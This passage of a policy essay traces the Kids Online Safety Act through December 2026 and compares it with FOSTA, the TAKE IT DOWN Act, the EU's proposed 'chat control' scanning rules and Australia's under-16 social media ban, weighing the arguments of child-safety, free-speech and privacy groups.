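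More than 20 other LGBTQ groups continued to oppose the bill, as did the ACLU, EFF and Fight for the Future. One of their objections was that the line between design and content is blurry, because the bill counts personalized recommendations as a design feature. A company can switch off infinite scrolling without judging any video, but to make its recommendations less depressing, it has to decide which videos are depressing, unless it stops personalizing them for minors. Sarah Philips of Fight for the Future pointed out that information about gun violence or climate change can also make teenagers anxious.

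The opponents also expected companies to overreact, as they had after a 2018 law, SESTA/FOSTA, removed their Section 230 protection for content linked to sex trafficking. Companies responded by taking down legal sexual material, including sex education. A letter published in Fight for the Future's *LGBTQ, reproductive, civil rights groups tell Congress to take their concerns* (2024) accused Congress of learning nothing from that law.

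Many of the remaining LGBTQ opponents worked in states whose legislatures were already restricting transgender people's rights. Nicole McAfee of Freedom Oklahoma thought the national groups had judged the bill without considering how it would combine with state laws. Kelsey Grunstra of the Massachusetts Transgender Political Coalition worried that different presidential administrations could interpret the bill's vague wording very differently. The rewrite had done little to address Grunstra's concern, because the president appoints the FTC's leaders.

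### The Senate vote and the House

The rewrite helped the bill in the Senate. The bill had 64 cosponsors in February 2024 (Sen. Blackburn's office, *Growing Momentum For The Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024) and 72 by July. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who had feared that the original version would allow political censorship, became a cosponsor after the changes. More than 250 organizations had endorsed the bill (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act One Pager*, 2024).

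On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3, together with a bill on children's privacy. In *Senate passes landmark bills to protect kids online, raising pressure on House*, Lima-Strong called this a major win for parents and young activists. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and one of the three opponents, had warned days earlier of a "Pandora's box" (Congressional Record, *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024*, 2024). He objected that the bill would create an unprecedented duty to reduce harms such as anxiety.

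The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version in September, but House leaders never brought KOSA to a floor vote. Some House Republicans had their own worries about free speech. The Heritage Foundation's *Kids Online Safety Act*, a paper written to win them over, conceded that concern about the bill's definition of a mental health disorder was legitimate, because the definition depended on current and future editions of the psychiatrists' manual. A conservative might distrust a Democratic FTC to apply that definition for the same reason LGBTQ groups distrusted Republican attorneys general.

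In December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, another coalition asked Congress to reject both versions. In a letter published by LGBT Tech (2024), it warned that the FTC and the Justice Department could use the duty of care to suppress LGBTQ content and information on reproductive health. The February rewrite had relied on the FTC to protect LGBTQ teenagers from hostile state officials, but Trump would soon control the FTC. In July 2025 the agency held a workshop on what it called the dangers of "gender-affirming care" for minors. The workshop doesn't prove that the FTC would have used KOSA against videos on the subject, but Grunstra's concern about changes of administration looks better founded than it did in early 2024.

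### The House bill without a duty of care

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in May 2025. That December, House Republicans introduced a version that had no duty of care and would broadly override state laws, and parents' and child-safety groups opposed it. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce Committee combined it with other bills in the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which Republicans approved over Democratic opposition. Democrats complained that it would override too many state laws without setting a good enough federal standard, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

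In June the committee's leaders, the Republican Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Frank Pallone, agreed to let states pass stricter laws and to add privacy protections for minors. The House passed the revised bill on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds it needed under an expedited procedure. Days before the vote, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the sponsors had also dropped a requirement that platforms' policies on harm take technical feasibility into account and removed a clause protecting security tools such as encryption.

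Under the House text, a platform must have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial harm from deception. The 14-year-old in the earlier example would get controls for limiting addictive features and opting out of recommendations, and her parents could restrict her time on the app. But the platform would have no general obligation to prevent eating disorders. In her case, that omission matters more than the words "duty of care", since both chambers' bills require only reasonable measures. The wording matters more where both bills list the same harm. On drug sales, for example, an official enforcing the House bill would mainly examine a company's policies, while under the Senate bill the FTC could also ask whether the recommendation system was introducing teenagers to dealers.

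The House bill is stronger in some other ways. State attorneys general could enforce all of it, which is less dangerous for LGBTQ teenagers than it was in 2022 because the bill's list of harms leaves out mental health harms, which a hostile official could interpret too broadly. The Senate's sponsors had dealt with the same danger by letting only the FTC enforce the duty of care, so no one else could act if the FTC neglected it. Texas's biometric privacy law went unenforced for 13 years for a similar reason.

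Pallone stressed that states could still adopt their own duty of care. But the clause that preserves state laws giving minors "greater protection" might also cover a law that treats transgender content as harmful. States can already try to pass such laws, so the House bill would leave an existing danger in place.

Fifteen children's and medical groups endorsed the KIDS Act on the day of the vote, praising its safety and data protections in particular, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Blackburn had made the duty of care a condition of her support, and Blumenthal had called the revised bill "dead in the Senate" (quoted in MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026)). At a briefing held by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a group that campaigns against sexual abuse and pornography, the law professor Mary Graw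 Leary said the bill would shield companies from families' lawsuits. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, thought it would let companies throw out cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California.

Leary and Cantwell were probably too pessimistic. The bill expressly preserves state laws on injury and product liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). Such clauses don't always protect lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with the purpose of a federal rule, even though the federal car safety law preserved injury claims. Companies could make a similar argument about the KIDS Act, but its clause is more explicit. An easier argument to make to a jury would be that following the federal rules showed they had been careful.

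### The texts compared

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended KOSA with the duty of care intact (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The Senate bill covers more services than the House's KOSA provisions, including video streaming. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares the two bills in detail. The table traces the main wording from 2022 on.

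| Text | What a platform must do | Mental health harms covered | Who enforces this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, February 2022 | "Prevent and mitigate" risks from "materials on, or engagement with, the platform" | Self-harm, suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse and "other matters" that endanger health | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Senate draft, December 2022 | Take "reasonable measures" in design and operation | Mental health disorders in general | FTC and state attorneys general |
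| Passed by the Senate, July 2024 | Use "reasonable care" in creating "any design feature" | Anxiety, depression, eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviors | FTC |
| Passed by the House, June 2026 | Have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" | None | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Approved by Senate committee, August 2026 | Use "reasonable care" in creating "any design feature" | Eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviors; anxiety and depression in limited cases | FTC |

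According to Modern Action's summary, *Kids Online Safety Act*, the current Senate bill keeps the limit on state attorneys general. It also narrows the FTC's power, because anxiety and depression now count only if a doctor could diagnose them from verifiable symptoms and they are related to compulsive use of the platform. A teenager who becomes anxious after watching a few videos about climate change would not qualify, which addresses Philips's example. Paul and the Heritage Foundation had also objected to the mental health provisions, so the change can't be credited to Philips alone.

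Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, supports the Senate text. Its director, Josh Golin, thought it would be the most important new law for children's online safety in almost three decades, according to LaCasse's *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*. EFF opposes both bills, mainly because of age checks. Many of the rules in each bill apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, and both bills define knowledge to include some cases in which the company doesn't know but should. Both bills include a statement that they don't require age verification, but EFF's Joe Mullin argued in June that companies would ask for identity documents or scan faces to avoid liability. This objection is hard to address by amendment because a platform can't treat children differently without some way of telling which users are children.

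The trade group NetChoice opposes the Senate bill and described the House version as a real improvement, though still unconstitutional. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected to the House bill because it would let officials redesign the places where people communicate. NetChoice represents the companies and the foundation's purpose is to protect speech, so their positions don't show a split among child safety advocates. The fifteen children's and medical groups and Fairplay are a clearer example of such a split, because they want the same protections for children but disagree about whether to accept a federal law without a duty of care.

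### What the delay cost

Blumenthal told the Senate in 2024 that a mother had asked the sponsors early on, "When will you stop them from killing our children?" He expected the House to pass the bill that fall. Parents and sponsors say more children die each time the bill is delayed. An installation in Los Angeles in February 2026 showed images of 50 children who had died on giant smartphones.

No one knows how many deaths the law would have prevented. The 2022 bill gave companies 18 months to prepare. If the 2024 bill had done the same and become law that fall, the duty would have started in about the spring of 2026, so by December 2026 children had gone roughly eight months without that legal protection because the House did not act. Companies would probably have made some changes earlier, but they might also have persuaded judges to suspend the law on free speech grounds. Some platforms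 have added protections voluntarily, such as Instagram, which now makes teenagers' accounts private by default. But companies can withdraw these features, and the Congressional Research Service cites a study that found some of them do not work as described.

The opponents weigh the delay against the risk that teenagers would have lost access to information and support online if the law had passed. The strength of that argument depends on which version Congress would have passed. The 2022 bill would have let any state attorney general sue over almost any content that could affect a child's health, while the 2024 text would have let only the FTC decide whether to sue, and only over a short list of harms.

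According to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), the immediate push in the Senate by November 2026 was for another child-safety measure. Senators had added it to the annual defense bill, and it would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Nothing reported by early December suggests that the full Senate has voted on the new KOSA. If the two chambers don't agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill for a fourth time.

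## Duties to remove or detect harmful content

Opponents of the Kids Online Safety Act feared that platforms would hide lawful videos to avoid lawsuits. The same fear applies more directly to laws about particular kinds of content, which may punish a company for carrying the content, require it to remove the content on request, or require it to search users' files and messages. A US law on sex trafficking, a US law on intimate images and a proposed European Union regulation on child sexual abuse have divided groups that work for the victims.

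### Why a platform may remove too much

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of 2025, gives websites 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown. Each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A website may have no quick way to check whether the person consented. The law protects a company that removes a lawful photo in good faith.

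If a company thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a request to remove a photo is valid, leaving the photo up costs it about $53 on average if the government catches every mistake, or about 53 cents if it catches one in 100. Either figure is far more than one photo earns, and having a moderator look into the request might cost several dollars, so the cheapest policy is to remove the photo without looking into the request.

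A duty to remove harmful content may lead platforms to take down lawful posts by the people the law is meant to protect. Filters can't easily distinguish an abuser's post from a survivor's account of abuse, or an advertisement for a trafficked teenager from safety advice shared among adult sex workers.

A company with no duty to remove harmful content can ignore victims without penalty. Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove a fake nude image of Elliston Berry, who was 14, the Free Speech Center reported. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said a visit from Berry and her mother inspired the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The risk that companies will remove too much is therefore a weak reason to have no removal duty at all. It is a better reason to add safeguards against wrongful removal, such as penalties for knowingly false requests or a right to appeal for the person who posted the image. However,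 an appeal might put a real victim's image back up.

### FOSTA and the websites that closed

Backpage, a classified ads website, carried many ads for sex, some of them for trafficked children. Victims who sued the company lost because Section 230 shielded it. Congress responded in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA.

FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards a contribution to sex trafficking. The law also removed Section 230's protection for some websites against lawsuits by victims and prosecution by states. Although FOSTA doesn't require websites to remove anything, they can rarely tell whether a person in a sex advertisement is working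 freely, so the safest course is to carry no such advertisements.

Anti-trafficking groups disagreed about the bill. Shared Hope International and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two groups that work with exploited children, supported it. Supporters promised the bill would give law enforcement tools to go after websites commonly used for commercial sex, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). Freedom Network USA, a coalition of organizations that serve trafficking victims, feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage responsible websites from looking for trafficking and reporting it.

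Online advertising let sex workers check clients in advance, warn each other about violent ones and work indoors without a pimp. According to The New Republic, sex workers and trafficking survivors warned during the debate that banning the websites would make people in the sex trade more vulnerable.

The Justice Department also had doubts about the bill. In a letter on the day of the House vote, Assistant Attorney General Stephen Boyd warned that a definition taken from the Senate's version would give prosecutors more to prove in trafficking cases. He also thought a clause applying the law to past conduct raised a serious constitutional problem. The House passed the bill anyway, 388 to 25, and the Senate passed it 97 to 2.

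Companies reacted before the law took effect. Two days after the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its entire personals section in the United States, including the pages where people looked for dates or friendship. It said it could not risk its other services.

### What happened to the market

The FBI seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, five days before President Trump signed FOSTA. Prosecutors relied on older laws against money laundering and against using interstate commerce for prostitution. The timing makes FOSTA's effects hard to measure, because losing Backpage would by itself have disrupted the market.

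The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results in June 2021. By then federal prosecutors had brought one case under the aggravated form of the new offense, in June 2020. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), a law review article, identifies it as the case against CityXGuide, a website that had picked up some of Backpage's business. No victim had received restitution, and a court had dismissed the only damages suit brought under the same section. Officials told the GAO that the law was still new and that prosecutors had done well with other criminal statutes. The Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled such platforms, according to FEDagent's *GAO Releases Report on Online Sex Trafficking and Enforcement Actions*.

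Gretta Goodwin, who directed the GAO's work on the subject, thought it might be premature to call FOSTA useless after three years. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, she noted that its maximum sentence of 25 years is longer than those for money laundering or racketeering, which may make it attractive in some cases. She did not know of any more FOSTA prosecutions on the way.

The GAO also found that investigators had more trouble gathering tips and evidence because platforms had moved overseas, used complex payment systems, and lost business to social media, hobby boards and "sugar dating" sites. Losing track of the online market matters to investigators because defendants in 84% of federal sex trafficking cases in 2019 used the internet as their main way of finding buyers, according to OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals*. But the GAO could not separate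 the effect of FOSTA from that of the Backpage seizure, so the evidence does not support critics who blame FOSTA for everything that happened after April 2018.

The research on safety tends to support FOSTA's critics, but it is weak. The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp estimated that murders of women fell by 10% to 17% after Craigslist opened its erotic services section in a city. Sex workers are a small minority of murdered women, so an effect that large is hard to believe. In 2020 Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, published a survey on FOSTA and the end of Backpage. About a third of its online respondents reported more violence from clients, and nearly three-quarters said their income had become less stable. The sample was small, and people hurt by the changes were probably more likely to respond. No good study shows that FOSTA reduced trafficking,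 either.

Judges later narrowed both FOSTA's right to sue and its criminal provision. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out a lawsuit against Reddit over sexual images of children, ruling that a victim can use FOSTA only if the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking. That made the right to sue much less useful than its supporters had hoped. In 2023 another appeals court upheld the law but read "promote or facilitate" as covering only people who aid or abet prostitution, so publishing safety advice isn't a crime. Websites might have kept more lawful material up if they had known this in 2018, but by 2023 a company that had closed a risky, unprofitable section had little reason to reopen it.

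### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that helps victims of non-consensual intimate images, had campaigned for years to make publishing them a federal crime. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which created that crime for both real and AI-generated images and added a 48-hour removal rule. The group supported only the criminal provision. Its statement called the removal rule "highly susceptible to misuse" and probably "counter-productive for victims", Gizmodo reported.

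The group's first reason was the risk of false requests. According to a review on the website of NAAG, the state attorneys general's association, the law has no safeguards against malicious complaints. Anyone who dislikes a picture can claim that it is an intimate image. False requests could get lawful posts removed, and a large number of them could delay the response to real victims.

The second reason was that the FTC alone decides which platforms to pursue under the removal rule. *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed* quotes the group's complaint that the agency's chair had promised to punish platforms on ideological grounds. A platform on good terms with the administration might ignore victims without penalty, while one critical of it might remove anything an official disliked. President Trump added to this worry when he joked in his March 2025 address to Congress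 that he would use the bill for himself.

Free speech and digital rights groups raised broader objections. A February letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) argued that platforms could meet the deadline only with automated filters, which often take down lawful speech. The Act's criminal provision has exceptions for matters of public concern and consensual commercial pornography, but its removal rule doesn't, according to Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*. EFF gave the example of a fake video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, which someone had played on screens in a government office. Few people would call it intimate imagery, but a cautious platform might remove it on request. Another EFF article warned that services with end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from everyone except the sender and recipient, could not comply with requests about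 content they can't see and might give up encryption instead.

### Why other victims' groups supported it

Most groups for survivors of sexual violence thought the removal rule was the best part of the law. Fast removal matters because copies spread. NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, from a national network of domestic violence organizations, describes survivors' long, often fruitless attempts to get images removed from several platforms while they face harassment and threats to their jobs and housing.

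In an April 2025 letter led by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, or NCMEC (2025), supporters also cited teenage boys who had killed themselves after blackmailers threatened to publish their pictures. Prosecution comes too late for these boys, and the blackmailers may live abroad. More than 185 organizations signed the letter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. They included the anti-sexual-violence group RAINN, the AI policy groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and several platform companies, including TikTok, X and Roblox. Companies may find a removal duty easier to accept if it protects them when they remove too much.

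Federal law also filled gaps between state laws. Omny Miranda Martone of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association told The 19th that images often cross state lines and that a national rule would keep victims from "falling through the cracks". Susanna Gibson, whose group MyOwn Image also signed the letter, worried that federal prosecutors might not have time to bring many criminal cases. If she is right, the removal rule will matter more to most victims than the new criminal offense.

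In *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation answered the free speech critics by arguing that platforms already remove copyrighted films quickly after a complaint, so the system works. Copyright law does show that large platforms can act fast, but it also lets the person who posted the material object and get it restored, and it makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages. The February letter pointed out that people abuse the copyright system even with those protections.

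Copying the copyright rules in full would hurt victims. Under those rules, if the person who posted the material objects, the platform generally puts it back after about two weeks unless the person who complained goes to court. A woman could have to sue her former partner to keep her naked picture offline. Congress could have chosen safeguards that don't slow down genuine requests, such as penalizing knowingly false ones and applying the exceptions it had already written for the crime. Penalties might deter some real victims, but limiting them to deliberate lies would reduce that risk.

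The critics had little chance to bargain over these details. In 2024 Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, held up an earlier version of the bill and won a few modest changes, according to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025). EFF reported that the House committee's leaders rejected every amendment in 2025. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2.

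### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms had a year to prepare. The National Law Review reported that the FTC reminded major platforms of their duties by letter on May 11, 2026. On May 19, the agency began enforcing the rule and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to use the website. The agency does not seem to have announced a lawsuit or fine against any platform by early December.

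Six months without a case could mean that platforms are complying, that the agency is still investigating, or that it is putting little effort into enforcement. The law doesn't make platforms publish how many requests they receive, refuse, or grant by mistake, so outsiders can't tell how often platforms remove lawful images or whether victims get help faster. Requiring platforms to publish those numbers would have placed little burden on them and let Congress find out which side was right.

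State laws on intimate images remain in force, so victims keep their existing protections. This makes the dispute milder than the one over federal AI bills. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative could object to the removal rule and still expect to benefit from the rest of the law.

### Searching private messages in Europe

A removal duty starts with a complaint, but most abused children never see the images that adults exchange, so they can't complain. In May 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, therefore suggested a duty to detect. Its proposed regulation on child sexual abuse would let a court or independent authority order a service to search for abuse. Tuchtfeld (2022) explained that an order would require a significant risk that people would use the service for abuse, and that nearly any popular messaging or email service would meet this condition. An order could cover every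 customer, whether or not the police suspected them. Critics called the plan "chat control".

The proposal covered searches for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming. Software finds known images by comparing each file with digital fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already confirmed as abuse. It finds new images by estimating whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, and it finds grooming by checking conversations for signs that an adult is trying to exploit a child. End-to-end encryption prevents all three searches on the company's servers, so the company would have to check content on the user's phone before encrypting it, which is called client-side scanning.

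The three searches have very different error rates. Suppose people send a billion photos a day through a service, and one in a million shows abuse. If software for detecting new images catches 90% of the 1,000 abusive photos and wrongly flags one harmless photo in 1,000, it produces 900 correct reports and about a million false ones. If fingerprint matching wrongly flags one photo in a billion, it produces about one false report a day. Human reviewers can discard false reports before they reach the police, but only by looking at other people's private pictures, including those teenagers send each other.

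### Two views of child protection

Eurochild, a network of children's rights organizations, and its allies in the European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group (ECLAG) wanted companies to have a legal duty to detect abuse. Under a voluntary system, companies can choose not to search, which leaves them with nothing to report. In December 2020, for example, a change in EU privacy law accidentally made it doubtful whether voluntary scanning was legal. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and NCMEC, which collects companies' reports, received 58% fewer from the EU over the next 18 weeks. The number of reports is a rough measure, because one picture can generate many reports and some lead nowhere.

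Der Kinderschutzbund, the German Child Protection Association, supported much of the proposal. In its statement to a parliamentary hearing, *Stellungnahme des Kinderschutzbundes Bundesverband e.V. zur Öffentlichen Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), it backed requiring platforms and file hosts to scan images on their servers for both known and new material. It rejected searching the private messages and emails of people not under suspicion, whether or not the messages were encrypted.

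The association argued that children have their own right to private communication, and that a child who feels watched may not confide in an adult who could help. Teenagers often send sexual pictures of themselves, which can be a crime, and German statistics already showed more young suspects. Large numbers of false reports could also take up investigators' time, while organized offenders mostly use other channels. The association suggested that investigators spend more time undercover where those offenders meet.

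The association also objected that customers would bear the consequences of a company's failure. Under the proposal, a service that did too little to reduce its risks could face an order, and its customers would then lose their privacy. The association compared this to monitoring every customer's account because a bank had ignored the rules on money laundering.

False reports are a serious concern for new images and grooming, as the example above shows, but much less so for known images. Searching servers for new material, which the association supports, would also produce false reports, though from files that people had uploaded to a platform. The association's privacy argument applies to all three kinds of message search, because even a perfect detector would have to read everyone's messages.

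### The Council gives up compulsory scanning

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the text of an EU law. In 2023 Parliament decided that a detection order should need a judge's approval, have a time limit and be used only as a last resort. The governments took much longer. Pingen (2025) reports in *CSAM Regulation* that Germany was among those that objected to compulsory scanning, and that Denmark, which was leading the Council's work, dropped the requirement in autumn 2025.

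On November 26, 2025, the Council agreed to permanently extend companies' permission to scan voluntarily. Companies would also have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services, and authorities could order them to remove material. Reuters' *EU states back away from forcing Big Tech to detect and remove* (2025) called the result a victory for US technology companies and anti-surveillance activists.

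Neither side of the child protection movement got everything it wanted. Eurochild regretted the loss of detection duties but welcomed the permanent permission to scan, the compulsory risk assessments and a clause requiring the Commission to reconsider detection duties within three years. ECLAG still wanted companies to be required to find and block known material. Privacy campaigners objected that scanning might not be voluntary in practice. One critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) thought the text would reward services that scanned and penalize those that did not. A company that fears a "high risk" label may well decide to scan, much as a platform removes a lawful photo to avoid the risk of a penalty.

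Der Kinderschutzbund's position has changed little. In *Kinderschutz im Netz* (2026), its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, it opposes scanning without suspicion, asks the government to protect end-to-end encryption, and supports targeted measures that a judge orders in individual cases. This is close to Parliament's position.

| | Whose private messages | Must companies scan? | What they may look for |
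|---|---|---|---|
| Commission (2022) | Every user of a service under an order | Yes, if ordered | Known images, new images, grooming |
| Council (2025) | Every user of a service that chooses to scan | No | Known images, new images, grooming |
| Parliament's negotiators (2026) | Suspects, with a judge's approval | Yes, if ordered | Known images |
| ECLAG (2025) | Every user | Yes for known images | Known images, new images, grooming |
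| Der Kinderschutzbund (2026) | Individual cases, with a judge's order | Yes, if ordered | Not specified |

US legislators have another reason to be careful about requiring companies to search for harmful content. The Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government makes a company search, a judge may treat the company as the government's agent and throw out evidence it found without a warrant. Riana Pfefferkorn made this kind of argument in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025), after the FTC reached a settlement with a large content platform that it accused of doing little to block abuse material. She predicted that the settlement would let accused offenders go free. European courts don't apply the same rule, so compulsory scanning in the EU wouldn't carry this particular risk.

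### The talks in late 2026

The temporary permission for voluntary scanning expired in April 2026, while the institutions were still negotiating the permanent law. In July the EU renewed it until April 3, 2028, for services without end-to-end encryption. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes a maneuver by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, to get the renewal through.

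By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law, but they still disagreed about unencrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) described the dispute as one between voluntary scanning of all users and compulsory scanning of suspects. A sixth round of talks failed over this dispute in late September, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

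According to a leaked German diplomatic cable of November 18, at least nine governments wanted companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming, and France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. Spain's representative cited a Spanish civil society group's discovery of more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That discovery is a good argument for searching platforms, which Der Kinderschutzbund also supports, but not for searching private messages.

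Ireland, which now leads the Council's work, considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups, according to the cable. The Irish presidency denied contacting them. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that Parliament would not change its position because courts would strike down any law that allowed mass surveillance.

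The agreement on encryption then came into doubt when a second leak, on December 1, showed that Ireland had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on users' phones, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Negotiators were also discussing a text with both voluntary scanning and broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, said this was no compromise because it would add new measures to the mass surveillance that Parliament wanted to replace. Breyer (2026), a longtime campaigner against the plan, wrote in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists had signed an open letter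 against scanning without suspicion.

National ambassadors discussed the Council's position on December 2, and the institutions plan to meet again on December 8. The less disputed parts of EU policy have moved faster. In June negotiators agreed on a separate directive that creates new crimes involving technology and gives victims more time to seek prosecution, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

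If the December talks fail, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028. From February 2027 they will have to publish how many matches they find and how often those matches are wrong, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog. The Commission must evaluate the temporary rules a year later. Legislators would then have much better evidence on false reports than they had in 2022.

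## Age limits for social media

The Kids Online Safety Act would let teenagers stay on social media but require companies to take more care of them. Australia instead requires platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, and the United Kingdom plans to do the same from May 2027. Prominent child-safety experts in both countries opposed the age limit. Among UK parents whose children had died, some supported it and others opposed it.

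### Minimum ages, age checks and design rules

Under a minimum age, a service may not give an account to anyone younger. Age assurance means any method of finding out how old a user is, such as asking for a birth date, estimating age from a selfie or checking an identity document. Design rules govern how a service treats its users, for example by banning endless feeds or stopping strangers from messaging children.

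A country can have a minimum age, age checks, or design rules without having the others. For years, most large platforms set a minimum age of 13 but did little to check users' ages. But design rules that apply only to children do require age checks, which is the Electronic Frontier Foundation's main objection to the Kids Online Safety Act.

Supporters and opponents of age limits both want fewer children harmed. Supporters would keep children off social media until they are older, largely because they no longer believe companies will make it safe. Opponents would make it safer and let teenagers stay. They think many will stay regardless of the law, and that some depend on social media for friends and support.

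Suppose 100 teenagers use an app and 10 of them would come to harm within a year. An age limit that gets 80 of the 100 off the app prevents about eight cases, if those teenagers don't come to harm somewhere else. A limit that gets only 20 off prevents about two. A design rule that cuts every user's risk by a quarter prevents two or three, and nobody loses an account. The better choice depends mostly on how many teenagers leave. A government can do both, but opponents fear that passing an age limit will reduce the pressure on it to do anything else.

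### Australia's law

Australia's Parliament passed its minimum age law in November 2024, and the law took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts, and can choose how. Children and parents face no penalty. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Because the law restricts only accounts, a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

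Parents had campaigned hard for the Australian law. One campaign, 36 Months, was named for the three years between 13 and 16. News Corp's newspapers ran another, Let Them Be Kids, which featured parents whose children had died. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* includes a photograph of that slogan, which supporters projected onto the Sydney Harbour Bridge on the day the law took effect. News Corp competes with the platforms for advertising, so it had a commercial interest that the parents did not.

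The campaigners could point to a government-commissioned study in which about 70% of children aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content online and about 14% had experienced grooming behavior, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Those figures are a good reason to act, but they don't show that closing accounts would help, since children can also meet groomers in games and private chats.

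In October 2024 more than 100 academics and experts in child rights and youth mental health signed an open letter to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, opposing Australia's planned age limit for social media. They thought an age limit was too crude and preferred safety standards for the platforms. The University of Sydney's *Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle* reports that public support for age limits stayed at around 60% to 80% despite such opposition. The critics had little time to seek changes to the bill, because a Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment.

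### The first year

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The Australian Government said the figure had reached 5 million by early March.

Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so these numbers must include many duplicate and forgotten accounts. Surveys are a better guide to what children did. In late January the regulator surveyed 898 parents and found that about seven in ten children who had used social media still had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, Shepparton News reported.

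The regulator's main evaluation follows the same families over two years, with advice from Stanford University's Social Media Lab. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents gave just before the law took effect and about three months later.

| | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
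| Children who had used a covered platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who had used Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who supported the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

The fall in account ownership would amount to roughly 200,000 children nationally. Social media use fell much less. Many of the children who lost their accounts kept using social media, either logged out or through someone else's account, and about three in five children still used it every day.

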